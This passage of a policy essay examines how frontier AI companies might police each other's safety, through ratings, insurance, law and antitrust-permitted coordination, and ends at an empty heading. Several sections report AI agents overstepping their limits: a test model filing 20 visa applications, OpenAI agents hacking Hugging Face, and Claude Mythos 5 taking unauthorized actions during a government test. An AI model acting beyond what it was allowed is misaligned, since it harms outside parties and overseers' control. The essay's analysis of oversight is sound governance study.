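According to Rees, the chief executives meet behind closed doors once a year, and INPO's president shows them every plant's rating with the company's name beside it. An executive whose plant has done badly has to sit among people who know that the plant could ruin them too, and who understand the technology well enough to reject a poor excuse.

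A poor rating can also raise a company's insurance premiums. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, backs up INPO's private pressure. In Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, that pressure worked only after the commission had acted. INPO criticized the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives left.

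Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American reactors in the decade after INPO's founding. It's hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Every company joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did.

### What an AI body could copy

The private ratings would be the easiest part for an AI body to copy. A's chief executive could learn from a rating of 1 to 5 whether B was keeping its safeguards, without learning how B trains its models. The rating would also be harder to dismiss as marketing, since an inspector would have assigned it. The companies would have to agree to this beforehand. METR tried to avoid comparing companies when it studied four of them.

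Inspectors on loan from rivals would be much harder to arrange. In INPO's early years most American electric utilities had regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could study another's plant without threatening its business. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn things worth a lot of money. Embedded evaluators who don't work for an AI company are a better fit, although they have less recent experience building frontier models. They would also have to report far more often than every two years, because a company can release several generations of models in that time.

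AI companies' fortunes also depend only partly on each other's safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the damage an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry's reputation as one reason companies may invest too little in safety on their own. But if B's model caused a disaster, A might win B's customers as well as face tougher laws. A nuclear company in the 1980s, by contrast, had little to gain from an accident at another company's plant.

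The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would start without government oversight or any announced enforcement powers. The Peach Bottom case suggests this is the plan's most serious gap. INPO's experts, ratings and insurance links were not enough to get the stubborn company that ran the plant to change until a regulator closed it.

### What xAI did after its rivals complained

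The AI industry has had one fairly clean test of public criticism. On July 9, 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the usual report on a model's safety tests. At the Seoul summit a year earlier, the company had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. Anyone could see almost immediately that the report was missing, and there was little to dispute.

Researchers at two rival companies objected publicly. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek normally publish such reports. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Both were posting their own opinions, and neither company appears to have made a formal complaint.

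Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI did not answer questions about whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Marks wondered publicly which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

Six weeks after the release, xAI published the missing report, its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The card is dated August 20, as is the Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025), which set out the company's thresholds and procedures. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* described the report as xAI's first model card. The company continued to publish reports on later models. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes tests that the company ran before release. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed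 in November, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April.

The rivals got what they wanted on the narrow norm that a company should publish a safety report, but much less on the substance. AI Lab Watch argued that the new framework reduced risk very little, and that the honesty test it relied on had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. About a week later, xAI released a coding model that failed that same test. Axios reported that by July 2026 the company had fallen from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's index.

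It's also unclear how much credit the critics deserve. xAI had already promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and the European Union's rules for new general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, between the criticism and the model card. The influence of law is clearer in later versions of the framework. At the end of 2025, xAI (2025) stated in a replacement framework that it complied with California's law on frontier AI, and in June 2026 xAI (2026) used terms from the European Union's code of practice.

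xAI reacted much faster to a different kind of embarrassment that month. An earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologized. When Grok 4 also misbehaved, by searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, the company changed the model's instructions and published the changes, all before Nolan's article of July 17. Users could see that fault for themselves, whereas a missing safety report bothered mainly specialists. Public criticism can probably get a company to publish a document, but Grok 4 was on sale for the whole six weeks, and nothing that its rivals said took it off the market.

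### The White House Accord

American companies have since made more formal promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

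AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the accord is under 400 words long and has four substantive points. Each company promises to build "robust internal controls" against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to stop its models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Each company also promises to work with an independent external auditor and to have a board committee review what the internal and external auditors find.

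The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

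A board review could help to stop executives from dismissing safety warnings. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from inside the company some months before its models first broke into other organizations' systems. Executives would find it harder to do that if an auditor had sent the same warning to the board. But a board committee represents the company it is judging, and B's directors may be no more willing than its managers to delay a profitable model.

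Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test of accountability from political theory. Others must be able to observe a company's conduct, and a competent body must be able to make the company justify it and impose consequences. The Food and Drug Administration does well on this test with medical devices because it can recall a product or withdraw its authorization. Under the accord, auditors could observe a company's conduct and the board committee could ask the company to justify it, but no outside body can impose consequences. Rost rates the voluntary commitments of frontier companies as the weakest design among six ways of governing AI, although the ratings are one person's judgment.

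The administration has been firmer about incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The White House's AI task force then told companies they must report and fix such incidents as a matter of national security. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the task force specified no penalties for companies that don't comply, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

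The task force's leaders later warned that late reports and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". They are also building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). This would give A a place to send a complaint about B. The group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it's unclear what would then happen to the complaint.

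### Why unverified promises bind only the willing

Companies that accept a voluntary norm are often those that would have behaved reasonably well anyway. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). No Chinese developer signed it either. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the signatories were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously agreed to take them.

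A company can also sign and then not cooperate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to govern AI models while people are using them, including ways to monitor their use and to verify which model a company is running. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari finds that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the users are not too skilled. An uncooperative company could lie about which model it was running.

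Most of what A knows about B's monitoring comes from B, which is a serious problem for self-policing. B's reports are useful if B is honest, but A has the most reason to worry when B is dishonest, and the reports won't reveal that. An embedded evaluator can check them if B lets one in. Otherwise, someone with legal authority has to do it.

Defenders of the accord can reply that voluntary steps often come before compulsory ones. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. California has already done this with safety frameworks. But Rugaber and colleagues also quote Alex Pascal, who runs a research center on the internet and society, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race itself will reduce the harm. Evidence from Responsible Care supports his argument on emissions, but less so on accidents.

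### The penalties in law

Three sets of laws now back some of the promises in safety frameworks:

| Law | What it requires of the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
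| The European Union's AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the serious risks of the most capable models, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose B has annual revenue of $50 billion and would earn an extra $100 million by skipping a safeguard. A $1 million fine would be only 1% of that gain, so B would come out ahead even if it were certain to pay. A fine of 3% of its revenue, or $1.5 billion, would deter B if it thought its chance of paying was above one in fifteen. European regulators can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which rivals cannot do.

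A state attorney general's lawsuit can matter even if the fine is small, because it would bring publicity and force B to produce documents. California also protects employees who report certain dangers, so regulators can learn about conduct that A can't see. A can also send its evidence to an official whose job is to investigate it, so B can't simply ignore the complaint.

However, penalties for breaking a framework give companies a reason to promise less. California largely lets each company decide what to promise in its framework, and a company that sets a precise threshold is easier to sue than one that says it will consider all relevant factors. If regulators punish broken promises but not weak ones, the most ambitious frameworks could carry the most legal risk.

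### A mutual insurer for AI companies

An insurer could charge a company more for a weak safeguard before anything goes wrong. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 with B's filter and 3 in 1,000 without it. A premium equal to the expected loss would be $10 million with the filter and $30 million without. B would save $20 million a year by keeping the filter, so it would not drop the filter for $5 million of extra sales. But the same saving would not persuade B to hold back a new model worth $500 million.

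Trout explains that insurers can also inspect a customer, make safety practices a condition of cover, leave the customer to pay part of any loss, and refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms. But insurance can create moral hazard, where a company takes less care because somebody else will pay for the damage. Cover makes the world safer only if the insurer's precautions outweigh that effect.

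Insurers often fail to make the companies they cover more careful. Critics of regulation by insurance point to insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, or that encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. AI companies could probably exploit this easily. If five insurers competed for an AI company's business, the company could choose the one that asked the fewest questions about its filters.

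Trout therefore proposes a single specialized insurer for a few major AI developers, ideally a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. It would cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. If five companies owned equal shares, each would bear a fifth of the insurer's losses. B's weak filter would then cost A money, so A would have good reason to want the insurer to inspect B thoroughly. Each company would have a financial stake in the others' safety, which competition for customers otherwise prevents.

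Insurance would also address a gap in ordinary liability. A company worth $200 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could lose only the $200 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. An insurer can charge for more of that risk in advance, provided its cover extends beyond what the company could pay. However, no insurer could realistically cover the very worst outcomes, some of which would leave nobody alive to file a claim.

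Insurers would also find it hard to set premiums, because they have no history of AI catastrophes to learn from. Their inspectors would have the same trouble as everyone else judging whether a safeguard works. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the research.

Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear by itself, because the most careless company would face the highest premiums and have the least reason to join. He wants a law that requires the major developers to carry this kind of cover. The law would also have to stop a company from buying the cover from an insurer that the company alone owned. Otherwise the company could set its own premium, and its inspector would report to it.

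## When agreement between rivals becomes unlawful or self-serving

Many of the stronger tools for policing AI companies, such as private ratings, a jointly owned insurer or a common limit on pretraining loss, require agreement between rivals, which competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to prevent. Its history also includes companies that met to discuss safety or pollution and agreed to do less about them.

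### Acting alike and agreeing to

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A company that makes a decision alone can't break it, even if a rival makes the same decision a week later. Suppose company A announces that it will wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research. Company B reads the announcement, decides that the competitive risk of waiting is now acceptable, and waits too. B has responded to A, but they haven't agreed on anything. If their chief executives had first promised each other to wait, that agreement could be an illegal conspiracy, even though the delays would be the same.

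Courts rarely have a record of a promise between rivals, so they often have to infer one. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator in Texas wrote to eight film distributors, asking them all to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received the letter, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy, even without proof that the distributors had talked to one another. But similar conduct alone isn't enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the court rejected a complaint that telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories, because the alleged facts could be explained just as well by each company acting in its own interest.

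Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering any justification.

| What the companies do | Is there an agreement? | Likely position in US law |
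|---|---|---|
| A publishes its own limit | No | Lawful, unless it amounts to an offer to rivals |
| B copies A's limit | Not from the copying alone | Lawful if B decided by itself |
| A and B exchange safety findings | Yes, to share information | Rule of reason, with more risk if the findings reveal commercial plans |
| A and B agree on a release standard | Yes | Usually rule of reason, with more risk if the standard shuts out a rival or delays products |
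| A and B agree to slow down | Yes | Possibly illegal per se |

Even a company that only publishes its own limit must word it carefully. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, brought a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had described, on a call with stock analysts, the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it, and Valassis settled.

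Anthropic said in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. A public statement about catastrophic risk is much easier to defend than an offer about coupon prices, but both are conditional on what rivals do, and conditional promises make restraint stable in a repeated game. A company would take the least legal risk by announcing a limit and keeping to it whatever its rivals did, but AI companies have been abandoning promises of that kind.

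### How courts treat shared information

Competitors can lawfully share a lot of information. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed an association of flooring makers to circulate average costs and past sales figures, which it also made public. In 1969 the court ruled against sellers of cardboard boxes who told each other the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. Judges look at what the information concerns, how old and specific it is, whether customers can see it, and how few companies share the market. Current prices and future plans are the riskiest subjects because they let rivals adjust to each other without making a promise.

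A company can easily defend warning its rivals about a new jailbreak. But few companies sell frontier AI, and a safety finding can contain commercially sensitive information. If company A tells company B that its next model has crossed a biology threshold and will be three months late while staff build a better filter, A has also revealed its release schedule. An intermediary could keep the schedule private by telling B only that models with certain abilities need a stronger filter.

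Lawyers' caution seems to have limited what companies discuss. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. The article's writers had advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in the argument, but they admit that competition and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating.

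The International Center for Law & Economics argues that legal uncertainty does harm mainly by leading companies to scale back projects or never start them. It repeats a suggestion that antitrust worries may discourage companies from jointly testing unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic left such models out of their 2025 exercise, but commercial secrecy would explain that just as well.

### Why a safety motive is not automatically a defense

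The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from competitive bidding. A customer had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, hasty work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing that competition was bad for their industry. The court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

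An agreement to slow down AI would face the same problem, since the companies would be arguing that competition itself makes their industry dangerous. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, though far fewer, so this distinction seems a weak basis for a company's legal advice.

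Safety can still count in an agreement's favor under the rule of reason when it improves competition. For example, a common test for biology filters could help customers compare models, and companies could then compete on their results.

Companies can also use standards to shut out competitors, however. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in a code that many states and cities wrote into law. Makers of steel conduit recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against it, supposedly because plastic was dangerous in a fire. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a plastic manufacturer's antitrust claim. AI companies that sell access to closed models could likewise vote for a release standard that no open-weight model can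 meet, and they might have both excellent safety reasons and a strong commercial motive for doing so.

### How carmakers agreed on a weak norm

In the 1950s the large American carmakers agreed to work together on smog and share their pollution-control patents royalty-free, which looks like the cooperation a safety advocate would want. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued them and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to delay pollution controls. According to the complaint, they agreed that none of them would install a new device before the others. They had also told California that exhaust controls were not feasible before the 1967 model year, though they could have had them a year earlier. After California approved devices from four outside manufacturers in 1964, the carmakers met the earlier date.

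The companies settled within the year without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on these allegations. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls. The alleged scheme makes economic sense, because a company that must share its invention with every rival gains little by inventing it first.

The facts of the European case are firmer because the companies admitted taking part. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. From 2009 to 2014, the three groups' engineers had met to discuss a system that sprays a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car with a larger tank can use more fluid between refills and clean its exhaust better. The companies agreed on tank sizes and how far a car could drive between refills, and assured each other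 that none would clean much beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. The commission called this a cartel even though nobody had fixed a price. It didn't object to other results of the same meetings, such as a standard filler neck for the tank.

AI companies could make a similar bargain with good intentions. Suppose company A would, on its own, wait 60 days before using a new model for research, company B 30 days and company C 14. If they meet to choose a common period and C refuses to wait longer, 14 days may be the only figure all three accept. The agreement does no harm if A still waits 60 days, but A's managers may find it hard to defend the extra 46 days once the whole industry has declared 14 sufficient.

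The German carmakers in effect capped how well their cars would clean exhaust. A safety standard is less dangerous if it sets only a minimum and leaves companies free to compete above it. An agreed slowdown is awkward because it sets a minimum level of caution but also caps output, and antitrust courts have traditionally been most hostile to limits on output.

Rivals that adopt a stronger standard can also be investigated. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW reached a deal with California on emissions standards stricter than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, then dropped it in early 2020.

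### The waiver request and the lawsuit

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei hoped leading AI companies could set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, ABC News reported. He wanted the US government to mediate their talks, or at least permit them through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. Chris Lehane, also of OpenAI, said collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption first, Kitson reported.

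Both men can be right, because much of the work Altman had in mind is already lawful. Companies can let in evaluators or run safety tests without promising each other anything about output. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Amodei's request makes the most sense for a shared limit on the speed of progress, which is much riskier legally.

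On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported the proposals in Amodei's essay on the day he published it. They say slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts generally protect such requests, even when competitors make them together.

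The subscribers could compare the essay to the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, since each company knew that the others had received the same invitation. But the distributors in that case imposed the specific restrictions requested in the letter, while these executives supported a general plan that depended partly on governments. A judge could well dismiss the complaint unless it contains better evidence of a commitment. If the case goes ahead, the subscribers could demand internal documents, including any about the companies' private safety work. A company that loses such a case must pay three times the damages.

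The court does not seem to have ruled in the case as of early December 2026. The suit may make companies more cautious even if it fails, because it shows their lawyers that public agreement about safety can be enough to get them sued.

### The bill for a limited exemption

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would give companies more protection when they share information and assistance to deal with certain AI security risks. The bill covers outside threats such as espionage and cyberattacks, as well as AI that people may be unable to oversee or shut down and AI that improves itself in ways that make the bill's other listed dangers more likely. Rival companies could therefore compare their safeguards against loss of control.

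The bill would also expressly protect agreements between companies to delay or limit a model. The companies would first have to notify the Justice Department, describing the risk and the proposed restriction. An earlier version, in the Congressional Record for July 13, protected only exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating such delays.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk, apart from an "insubstantial part". It would need internal controls to keep shared information from helping its ordinary business. The protection for information sharing doesn't extend to price-fixing or boycotts, so companies couldn't use it to shut out a rival whose filters were weak. The attorney general could seek an order against an agreement likely to increase the overall risk.

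These conditions would make crude abuse difficult, but the notices are a weak point. Companies would have to notify the department but would not need its approval, and the bill would keep their notices from the public. If three leading companies agreed on a delay that suited them, a smaller competitor might never see the terms.

The bill follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. The agencies had stated in 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle to such sharing, but Just Security reports that enough doubt remained for Congress to legislate. The 2015 law now depends on a temporary extension that ends on December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

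The AI exemption looks unlikely to pass. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow version in the annual defense bill. But Kitson wrote in September that AI legislation had little chance of passing before the end of the year.

### Guidance, safe harbors and legal duties

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate AI releases for safety should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One expert cited the engineers' case and warned that officials who accepted safety as an excuse for less competition might soon have to accept other social goals. Another pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A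 third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers' incentives had already proved inadequate.

Guidance would be quicker than a law. The agencies could describe which exchanges they consider harmless, or the Justice Department could issue a business review letter, which tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. But Just Security notes that such letters often take months and that no agency statement would stop private plaintiffs. Guidance would not have prevented the subscribers from suing in September. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so they now offer less guidance than they once did. They began asking for ideas on a replacement in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum.

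*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) surveys legal changes that would let companies work together directly, for example by testing each other's models, reporting incidents and near-misses, pooling computing power for safety work, and pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold. It proposes new agency guidance and laws modeled on existing protections for information sharing and joint research.

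One of those protections, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge registered joint ventures under the rule of reason and limits the ventures' liability to ordinary damages instead of triple. In 2004, Congress extended the act to bodies that write standards through an open and balanced process. The extension could help the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning if it gives outsiders a real say, but it would not protect the companies that take part.

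Pauses are the hardest case. Felstead's 2026 article discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause and high if they sign a joint agreement. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Verification, notice to rivals and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

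A law requiring the pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. But an American exemption would not protect them from the European Commission.

### Whether the leaders would set limits that suit them

Karpf's central charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He wants the government, not the industry, to decide how companies are tested and regulated.

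People with very different politics suspect that AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption is self-serving. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

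A leading company can sincerely support limits that also help it commercially. Suppose a release standard requires $20 million of testing for each new model. That is 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $200 million. The testing might be entirely justified, but it would also discourage new competitors.

The best reply to Karpf is that any limit that slows everyone equally will leave the leader in front. If that were enough to discredit a limit, no leading company could credibly propose a slowdown, and a company that is behind would have the opposite motive, to object. The leader may also have the most sales to lose, and Felstead finds it striking that a market leader would offer to halt its most lucrative work. Musk and Altman, whose companies compete with Anthropic, also supported the plan, but this is weaker evidence than it looks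 because all three companies could gain from rules that keep out newcomers.

It is more useful to ask whom a particular limit would restrict. By Anthropic's account, its proposal to lower the compute threshold for regulation would affect it more than most rivals, which counts against Karpf's charge. But a lower threshold could also bring in smaller developers that the current one doesn't cover. A limit deserves more trust if the companies it could exclude help write it, and if it expires unless someone shows it is still needed. The steel companies' campaign against plastic conduit would not have met the first condition.

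Amodei and Altman have both asked for federal rules, so Karpf and the companies are closer on the government's role than his criticism suggests. Their larger disagreement is about how far to trust the industry's own arrangements in the meantime. Karpf thinks the industry will capture any monitors that the government doesn't back, and compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He expects evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff do to apply for jobs there.

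Anthropic could partly address this by promising not to hire its evaluators for some years after they leave. After Enron, Congress imposed a narrower rule that stops a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit in the previous year. Each AI company could make such a promise alone without much legal risk, but if they all agreed to it, they would again need legal advice, because an agreement between employers not to hire certain people can break antitrust law.

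## What companies did when restraint was costly

AI companies accused of making self-serving safety proposals can respond by accepting a loss. Restraint is costly when a company gives up time, revenue or competitive position for safety reasons while its rivals remain free to advance. For example, company A would show costly restraint if it held back a finished model that had failed a safety test while company B kept selling a similar one.

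Companies also delay models for many other reasons, so a delay counts only if it passes four checks:

- The company could have gone ahead. A model that isn't finished, or that a government has blocked, doesn't count.
- The company lost something. Signing a statement costs very little.
- Its rivals could keep going. If everyone stops together, nobody falls behind.
- Safety explains the delay better than anything else does, such as a shortage of computing power or a fault that would have annoyed customers.

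The last check is the hardest to apply, because a model that lies to its users is both dangerous and hard to sell.

### When pressure won in 2025

The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. Some testers of o3, which was about to launch, had less than a week. People familiar with the tests said OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation probably has made some tests more efficient, but the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that people need time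 to find dangers that automated tests weren't designed to detect.

Companies also released models before their safety reports. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published safety information about three weeks later, explaining that the launch had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI published its report on Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model. A late report doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests. But Google and OpenAI each justified its decision with a label it had given its own model, and that label left it with less work to do before launch.

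### The summer of 2026

Companies began to behave differently after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. That month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that each faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted Washington to back work with other countries on ways to control how fast automated AI development goes.

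The statement's signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of Meta AI and senior staff at Google. They asked for the ability to slow down without calling for a slowdown, so signing committed nobody to a loss. John Schulman, chief scientist of the newer company Thinking Machines, gave a better reason to sign when he wrote that the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. That helps in an assurance game, because a company can trust a rival a little more once the rival's chief scientist has said publicly that pacing may be necessary.

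Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". By early September, two companies had disclosed that they had stopped unilaterally, at least briefly, and OpenAI stopped again later that month.

| Pause | How long it lasted | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Two weeks for reinforcement learning (RL), longer for some other work | RL training of the newest models meant for release, and research jobs that could run code or reach the internet |
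| Anthropic, summer | "Several weeks" | Some training of unreleased models |
| OpenAI, late September to October 23 | About four weeks | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |

On August 18, OpenAI described its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned RL run was still on hold that day, and many research jobs were waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

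*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its risk report. But about two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this pause followed two incidents from late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government security test.

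These pauses are poor evidence that one company slows down because another has. Anthropic said it paused because of its own incidents. OpenAI seems to have announced its two-week halt only after it was over, so Anthropic probably didn't know about the halt while it was happening and couldn't have been reassured by it.

They also meet the four checks only moderately well. Both companies lost time, and no law required them to stop. But each had just learned that its agents could do things on the open internet that nobody had asked for, and it needed to fix the problem for its own sake. That makes the decision to stop weaker evidence of restraint.

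OpenAI's new monitoring is a more convincing sacrifice because it keeps using computing power after training resumes. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If OpenAI has a fixed number of chips, it can use only about 83% of them (1 ÷ 1.2) for the work itself, while a rival that doesn't monitor its models can use all of its chips.

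### Amodei's plan and its endorsements

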